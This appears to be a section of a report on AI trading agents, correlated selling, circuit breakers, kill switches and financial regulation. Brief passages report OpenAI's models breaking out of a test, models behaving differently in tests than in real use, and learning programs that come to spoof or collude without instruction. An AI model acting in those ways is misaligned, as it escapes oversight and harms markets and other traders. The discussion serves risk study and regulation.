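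### Why the experiments disagree

Many of the differences come from whether the designs give agents the same information and whether they let agents gain by doing what others do.

| Experiment | Agents' information | Does it pay to match the others? | What language models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Different, often conflicting signals | Sometimes | Followed their own signals |
| Ross and colleagues, false comments | The same falsehood | No | Often traded the wrong way together |
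| Anand and colleagues, no private signals | The same facts | Yes, at middling θ | Split |
| Anand and colleagues, private signals | Slightly different signals | Yes, at middling θ | Reasoned alike |
| Saxena and colleagues | The same prices | Yes | Anything from stability to bubbles |

Agents seem most likely to trade alike when they read the same information and it points clearly in one direction. When they have to guess what others will do, whether they trade alike depends on whether something gives them a common expectation. A market crash could create both conditions, since everyone sees the same falling price and has reason to sell before the others do. None of these experiments combines a sharp fall in prices with borrowed money and forced sales.

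A simulator's design can also create or hide similarity between agents. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) argues that agents' behaviour is hard to control when a single prompt must both interpret the news and make each trader different. It proposes having a model interpret the news once for each type of investor, then using separate rules to turn that interpretation into individual trades. This design choice gives investors of the same type nearly the same interpretation. Anand and colleagues describe Lopez-Lira's 2025 simulated stock market as an open-source framework in which language models trade against value investors, trend-followers and market makers, so researchers can change the mix of traders and run the market again.

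### Trading while the chatbot is down

There is much less evidence from real markets. In their June 2026 slides, Hansen and Lee wrote that market-wide effects had not yet appeared because adoption was still early. The clearest real case of AI agents trading alike is still the one in which Barton and colleagues' accounts rushed into one token, and the cause is uncertain.

When a popular chatbot goes down for technical reasons, investors who depend on it lose its advice, while the news and everyone else's trading continue as usual. Outages therefore offer a natural test of whether chatbots affect trading. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in the shares of companies with fresh news. This suggests that enough people were trading with ChatGPT's help to affect total volume.

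A drop in volume during a chatbot outage doesn't show whether the small investors using it were trading alike, however. Volume would fall by the same amount whether the outage stopped 1,000 purchases or 500 purchases and 500 sales. A better test would be whether small investors' orders become less one-sided while the chatbot is down. Even that would mostly capture people who ask for advice, and they may react to the advice differently from an agent that trades by itself.

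### Orders labelled by model

Researchers could settle much of this with records of individual orders. Each record would need to include the model and its version, the agent's standing instructions, what it had just read, and the size and direction of the trade. Researchers could then check whether, at the same moment and after the same news, accounts that use the same model buy and sell together more often than accounts that use different models.

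Such data would have to be extensive, because a correlation too small to notice in an experiment can matter in a large market. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell one share, with equal probability:

| Correlation between any two agents | Typical difference between purchases and sales |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 shares |
| 0.01 | 105 shares |
| 0.1 | 318 shares |

A correlation of 0.01 more than triples the imbalance, but nobody would detect it by comparing a few dozen agents.

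Ross and colleagues call for audits that measure correlation across a population of models, and raise the possibility of requiring firms to disclose which models they use. Disclosure alone wouldn't establish the cause of any similarity in trading. Customers who choose the same model may also like the same shares, and a model that is popular with cautious investors would seem to make them sell together even if their caution were the cause.

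A broker could test whether copies of a model trade alike when a new version comes out. It could move a randomly chosen half of its willing customers to the new version first and compare the two groups' orders over the following weeks. If copies do trade alike, orders should match more closely within each group than between the groups. If orders match just as closely between the groups, shared news or the customers' own tastes would be a more likely explanation for the similarity, and switching models would do little to make their trades more varied.

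## Whether circuit breakers, kill switches and market law would hold

Comparing two groups of customers' agents takes weeks, while a crash can be over in minutes. Markets already have safeguards that act within minutes, and laws against slower kinds of harm. But most are meant for faulty orders, sudden falls and dishonest traders, so they are better suited to some dangers from AI agents than to others.

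| What goes wrong | Main safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One program sends faulty orders | Order limits and a kill switch at the firm | Harm from many orders that are each within the limits |
| Many programs sell and prices plunge | Trading halts | Owners who still have to sell afterwards |
| Market makers withdraw | A duty to keep quoting | Large sales, because the required quotes are small |
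| A program learns to mislead other traders | Manipulation law | Cases in which nobody intended it |
| Programs learn to keep spreads wide | Competition law | Cases in which nobody agreed to it |

Market makers' duty to quote can work as intended and still be too weak a safeguard. After the 2010 crash, US regulators banned stub quotes, which are placeholder quotes far from the market price. In most large shares, market makers must now keep their bids within 8% of the best bid. This should prevent trades at a penny, but a bid for 100 shares is usually enough to satisfy the rule.

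### Halting the whole US market

A circuit breaker halts or limits trading when prices move too far too fast. All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

These thresholds date from after the 2010 crash. Under the earlier rules, a 10% fall in the Dow could stop trading only before 2:30 p.m., and after that it took a 20% fall. The Dow reached its low that day at about 2:47, when it was down 9.2%, so the market-wide breaker wasn't close to being triggered.

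The current circuit breaker first stopped trading in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It tripped four times in eight trading days, always at the 7% threshold.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March 2020 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March 2020 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March 2020 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index ended lower than it had been when the halt began, so the halts didn't end the selling. They may still have helped, since the index never reached the 13% threshold and trading resumed in an orderly way. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But its members had helped run the system they were judging, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved on those days without the halts.

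A halt should help most when the price is wrong and somebody can find that out quickly. The White House denied the false tariff headline of April 2025 within minutes, for example. If a thousand agents had sold on such a story, a 15-minute halt would have given most of them time to read the denial. A halt does much less for a fund that has to repay a loan, because it will owe the same amount when trading resumes.

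Halts could also make agents trade at the same time, because agents that normally run at different moments would all have time to prepare orders for the reopening. Exchanges reopen with an auction, which lets buyers gather too, but if the agents have all drawn the same wrong conclusion, the halt would concentrate their sales in that auction.

### Price bands for single shares

A separate system, limit up-limit down, covers individual US shares. For most large companies, trades must stay within 5% of the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, the lowest permitted price is $95. If sellers are offering shares at $95 and nobody buys them for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The limits are wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares, and for many shares near the end of the day.

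The bands stop a single order from taking a share to an absurd price, but they move with the average price, so a share can still fall a long way in steps. They worked badly on the morning of 24 August 2015. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 securities that day, many of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Market makers price such a fund from the shares in it. When some of those shares had paused or not yet opened, market makers couldn't tell what the fund was worth or protect themselves by selling the basket, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Exchanges later changed the reopening auction so that a pause lasts longer if buy and sell orders are still badly unbalanced.

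*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, 2019) found that pauses on NASDAQ helped prices reflect the news, but that volatility and spreads rose afterwards. It also found that traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. The usual description of a halt as a cooling-off period therefore seems wrong for single shares, though a pause can still be worthwhile if it leads to a better price.

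### Selling before the market closes

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 and abandoned it a week later. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, hitting 7% only about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both again, this time about two minutes after the pause, and investors could trade for only about a quarter of an hour all day. The regulator suspended the breaker that night.

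Traders who fear a closure have a reason to sell before it happens, which makes the closure more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose an index that started the day at 100 has fallen to 93.5, the market will close if the index reaches 93, and a fund needs cash by the evening. If the market closes before the fund can sell, borrowing the money overnight will cost it the equivalent of 2 index points. With a 20% chance of closure, waiting has an expected cost of 0.4 points, so the fund would accept a price up to 0.4 points lower to sell immediately. If other funds do the same and the chance rises to 60%, it would accept a price up to 1.2 points lower, but a fall of only 0.5 points is enough to close the market.

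The theoretical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar result. Investors who have borrowed can't adjust their holdings during a closure, so they sell some of them as the market nears the threshold. Prices fall further and swing more, and the market hits the threshold more often than it would if the breaker didn't affect anyone's behaviour.

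China's experience fits this explanation, but other factors may also have contributed to the selling. A ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and investors were worried about the currency and the economy. The circuit breaker was also unusually badly designed. Chinese shares often moved by 5% in that period, and the threshold for closing the market was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for a short pause. In the US, the first and second thresholds are six points apart and both trigger halts of only 15 minutes, so a seller has less to fear from waiting. The episode is therefore much stronger evidence against China's thresholds than against circuit breakers in general.

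AI agents might make the magnet effect stronger. Circuit-breaker thresholds are public, and language models have probably been trained on text about them. In the simulated fund run that Anand and colleagues studied, agents reasoned alike once they had a shared reason to expect others to leave, and a published threshold could provide such a reason. Researchers could test this fairly easily by adding a circuit breaker to such a simulation and varying the threshold.

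Halts also work only where someone can stop most of the trading. Adrian (2026), of the International Monetary Fund, warns that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in private or fragmented markets. The 2016 halt in sterling futures removed a price that other markets relied on, but currency trading continued elsewhere. No authority could have stopped trading on all crypto exchanges in October 2025.

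### Limits inside each firm

Regulators also require firms to stop bad orders before they reach the market. In the US, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, covers brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give customers access. Their systems must reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2013, when Knight Capital paid $12 million over its faulty software.

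The EU's rules for algorithmic trading are more detailed. A firm must test an algorithm before using it or substantially updating it. Its systems must be able to handle twice the highest message traffic of the past six months and raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. It also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing on how national authorities should supervise such trading.

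It is unclear when a program that learns continuously has had a "substantial update". It may trade quite differently from a year ago even if its owner hasn't touched the code. Requiring new tests after every change would make continuous learning impractical. It might be better to require them when the program's behaviour changes, such as when it places much larger orders in the same simulated conditions, but firms and supervisors would first have to agree on those conditions.

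Even if every firm complied perfectly, a gap would remain, because each limit applies to one firm at a time. At the worst moment of the 2010 crash, bids in the E-mini totalled about $58 million. Thirty firms that each sent a $2 million sell order would have used up all of them. Each order would have passed its own firm's checks, since $2 million is small for that market.

Price checks have the same weakness if they compare an order with the latest price. For example, if ten firms each reject orders more than 2% below the last trade, they can still sell in turn at 2% below it. Every order passes, and the price falls by about 18%.

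Firms could use tighter limits, but these would also reject sensible orders in a fast market. For example, they might block an order to buy after a 10% fall as a likely error. And if every firm's system stops trading at the same level of volatility, the limits can cause the kind of general withdrawal that emptied the order books in 2010.

### Switching agents off

A kill switch quickly stops a system from trading. It is most useful when one agent is clearly malfunctioning. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, US banks began examining ways to disconnect an agent quickly, according to Mediafax's *Băncile americane, în alertă din cauza inteligenței artificiale. Ce riscuri au descoperit*, a Romanian account of Reuters reporting. They were also working out how to identify what an agent had done before it was stopped, and preparing other ways to process loans and detect fraud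 while it was off. Some capped how many operations an agent could carry out, to limit the damage from a fault before anyone noticed it.

These preparations matter because a kill switch stops new actions without undoing old ones. An agent may have bought $10 million of shares and be about to sell $10 million of futures to offset the risk. Stopping it between the two trades leaves the firm with an unintended $10 million bet on the market.

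In *Agents of change*, her June speech at a European Central Bank forum, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question to explore through simulations, along with whether agents could be given goals that include the public interest.

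If a kill switch stopped only AI agents, its effect would depend on whether they were mainly buying or selling. In a hypothetical market, agents posted $30 million of the $50 million in bids, and people want to sell $25 million.

| Situation | Agents want to sell $40 million | Agents want to sell $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Agents keep trading | $65 million of sales for $50 million of bids | $35 million of sales for $50 million of bids |
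| Someone stops all agents | $25 million of sales for $20 million of bids | $25 million of sales for $20 million of bids |

The switch reduces the shortage of bids from $15 million to $5 million in the first case, but creates a shortage in the second. Blocking only the agents' sales would look better in both cases, but an agent that couldn't sell what it had bought would have good reason to stop bidding the next time prices fell.

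Whoever controlled a kill switch for AI agents would have to know, within minutes, which orders came from agents and whether those agents were causing the fall. Investigators of past crashes often needed months to establish much less. A market-wide halt stops everyone, but it doesn't require that information, which is a strong reason to prefer it in an emergency. A kill switch for agents makes more sense after someone discovers a specific problem, such as a faulty update to one widely used model.

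A kill switch would also harm some customers. An agent might be protecting its owner with a standing instruction to sell, and the owner may be asleep when the switch stops the agent. Brokers could reduce this problem by letting customers trade by hand during a stop, but thousands of people logging in to complete their agents' sales could bring back the selling that the stop was meant to prevent.

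### Manipulation that nobody intended

Halts and kill switches do nothing to stop a program that profits quietly by misleading others. Stopping it falls to the law on market manipulation, which in the US usually depends on what a person intended.

US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before it trades. Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, because prices keep changing, and a spoofer's records can look almost identical to theirs. Without some test of purpose, honest traders might stop quoting whenever they expected to change their minds.

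In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a US futures trader, in the first criminal trial for spoofing. He had used a program, but its designer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would work like a decoy. That instruction connected the program's behaviour to a person's purpose.

A learning program may never have been given such an instruction. Suppose its owner rewards it for buying at low prices. While experimenting, it places a large sell order, the price drops by two cents, and it buys and then cancels the sell order. The purchase earns a higher reward than usual, so the program does this more often. Nobody asked for a decoy, and the owner may see only that the program now buys at lower prices.

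An owner who learned of the pattern and let it continue would still be in a weak position, since prosecutors could argue that the owner intended it from then on. Intent would be harder to prove if the owner never checked. Some US manipulation rules cover recklessness, which might apply to a firm that ignored obvious warnings. Regulators can also punish poor controls without proving that anyone meant to manipulate the market.

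EU law depends less on intent. Its ban on manipulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal. Regulators can impose fines without proving intent, though criminal cases still require it. A trader can defend an order by showing that it was placed for a legitimate reason and followed accepted practice.

An effects test like this suits learning programs better, and extending it is probably the simplest reform for the US. The main objection is that honest trades also move prices and lead others to wrong conclusions. A pension fund that sells a large holding because it needs cash may make a company look troubled. The fund can easily explain its sale, but a firm whose network learned an odd pattern of orders may be unable to explain the pattern, even if it is harmless. Some useful trading would become legally risky because nobody could explain it.

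Another possible reform would require a firm to test a learning trader for known kinds of manipulation, monitor it afterwards and stop it if a pattern of manipulation appeared. The firm would be liable for failing to do this, whatever it intended. This seems better than making firms liable for every unforeseeable result, because it removes the advantage of staying ignorant. But it would cost small firms relatively more and work badly against manipulation nobody had thought to test for.

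### Coordination without an agreement

Competition law has a similar gap. In the US and the EU, the main ban on cartels applies only if firms have agreed or otherwise coordinated. Two firms that charge high prices because each expects the other to match a price cut usually do not violate this ban.

US prosecutors don't plan to drop the requirement to prove that competitors agreed when the case involves algorithms. In a criminal case, they must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Daniel Glad, an official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, described algorithmic collusion cases as "more conventional than they look on first inspection", according to Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code*. He said prosecutors could prove an agreement if firms knowingly let a shared system use their confidential data to set one another's prices. He also argued that software makes collusion easier to detect,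 because it leaves logs, queries and timestamps.

On Glad's reasoning, two market makers should expect an investigation if they send their confidential order data to one supplier and each knows that the supplier uses the data to set the other's spreads. They could instead each build a learning program and feed it only public quotes. If those programs learn to keep spreads wide, customers pay just as much, but the firms have exchanged no confidential data and there is no agreement to find in the logs.

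The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, takes the same approach. Mondaq reports that RealPage may train its model on competitors' combined data if the leases are inactive, the data are at least 12 months old and they identify no area smaller than a state. Old data are a poor guide to what a rival will charge tomorrow. A similar limit might help if trading firms shared a supplier, but it would not affect programs that learn from the order book.

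In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed forbidding firms from using pricing programs that support high prices by rewarding and punishing rivals, even if the firms had made no agreement. Investigators could test a program by feeding it different rival prices and watching how it responded. The audits by Tran and Yu show that such a test can work in a simulated market.

In finance, it is hard to decide which responses to ban. A market maker has to react to rivals' quotes because they contain information about what the asset is worth. If it ignored a rival that suddenly lowered its prices, it might buy from everyone who knew bad news about the asset. One of Tran and Yu's models learned to match price cuts because doing so raised its profit immediately, and this matching then protected high prices. A ban broad enough to cover this matching could also forbid ordinary competition.

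The cautious trading that Dou and colleagues found in noisy markets would be even more difficult to address by law, because it is hard to imagine a court requiring an investor to place larger orders. Testing for punishment is more worthwhile with market makers, because their rivals' quotes are visible.

### What supervisors said in 2026

UK supervisors have moved from general concern to simulations. In April, Breeden told Parliament that the Bank of England's testing would focus on herding that could amplify selling in stressed markets, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. She rejected a committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. By June, she said the question was whether the financial system as a whole could observe and contain agents' behaviour, and no longer only whether each firm used its models well.

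In November 2026, when the Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report*, its Financial Policy Committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, according to Business Quarter. It wanted safeguards to grow as firms gave agents more authority. This is reasonable, but it relies on firms and supervisors noticing when that authority has grown. A firm can raise an agent's trading limit a little every month without making a decision that looks important.

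The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK firms' conduct, told Parliament in October that it wasn't seeking new powers over AI. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Near-miss reports could be especially useful for incidents involving trading agents, because harmless episodes at two firms might turn out to have the same cause. In November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, the FCA told firms to show that they understood the controls needed "in real time and in stress situations", a standard that applies to each firm's systems separately.

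In the survey for the Federal Reserve's November report, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. CNA reports that they cited cyberattacks, complex borrowing by AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappointed. The figure is therefore poor evidence that market professionals fear trading agents.

Barr (2026) addressed trading agents more directly in a speech on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. According to TNOnline's *Fed*, a Brazilian report of the speech, he warned that similar models could synchronise trades and that algorithms could learn to manipulate or collude without explicit instructions. The second danger is harder for regulators to deal with because an explicit instruction is often the evidence they would need.

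The Financial Stability Board has focused on what each institution should do. In June it called on firms to create safeguards against AI risks, as PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reported, and it has drawn up 12 practices in areas such as management oversight, testing and incidents. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20 finance ministers about cyber risk, rising leverage and heavy investment in AI companies. According to Randall's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026), the most urgent warning was that many countries lack regulatory protocols for how firms develop and deploy advanced models. The Board wants authorities to coordinate such protocols.

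### Testing many agents together

The most direct way to look for collective harm is to put many agents in one simulated market. The Bank of England is doing this in Project Logos with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. AI agents act as portfolio managers, and the researchers want to know which features of the agents' design lead to herding. In a simulation, they could change one feature at a time, which is impossible in a real crash.

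A supervisor could go further and ask firms to submit their live trading agents for testing. Each test would need a thin order book, borrowed money and prices that respond to the agents' own orders, or it would miss the spiral of forced selling. It should also include market makers that can withdraw.

Twenty agents form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups, so supervisors could test only a sample. Firms would worry about exposing their strategies, and a result could be out of date after the next model update. Breeden also points to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. A safe result might therefore mean only that the test had left something out, so a dangerous result, which would show a specific way for the market to fail, would be more informative.

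Joint tests still seem worth running. Even a rough simulation could show that a popular standard prompt makes agents sell together, and a broker could then fix the prompt in a day.

### Labelling agents' orders

Supervisors need to know which agents are trading before they can compare a simulation with the real market. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA plans to work with firms and AI developers on a framework for agents' identity and authority, and has asked firms how they will recognise a customer's agent and check what it is allowed to do.

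EU firms already report which algorithm made an investment decision and which one executed it, but each firm assigns its own codes. Two firms that use the same language model can therefore report unrelated codes, and a supervisor couldn't see that they share a model. Adding the model's name and version to the reports would help at fairly low cost.

The labels should stay confidential. If traders could see that many orders came from one model, they could study how it reacted to news and trade ahead of it. Labels would miss orders that people place by hand on a chatbot's advice, and a firm that combines three models would have to decide what to report.

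### Limits on shared models

Making agents less alike would remove some of the danger, so a regulator might cap the share of trading that depends on one model. How much this helps depends on how different the replacement model is. Suppose a very large number of agents use one model, and the trades of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Half of the agents then switch to another model, whose users' trades have the same correlation with each other.

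| Correlation between users of different models | Fall in the typical imbalance of orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 5% |

The bottom row may be closer to reality, since Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different developers reacted in similar ways. A cap could then force customers onto a worse model while adding very little variety. It would also be hard to enforce when a supplier sells one model under several names.

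The case for using more than one supplier is stronger when the danger is a faulty update or an outage. The Bank of England said in November that recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services showed why financial firms should avoid depending on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). A second supplier protects against such a failure even if its model usually makes the same trades as the first.

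A limit on how much agents can borrow may be more cost-effective, because fewer of them would be forced to keep selling when prices fell. Lenders can set such a limit without knowing which model an agent uses or why it bought. Customers would give up some profit in good years. The limit would also have to be in place before prices fell, because tightening it during a crash would force the sales it was meant to prevent.
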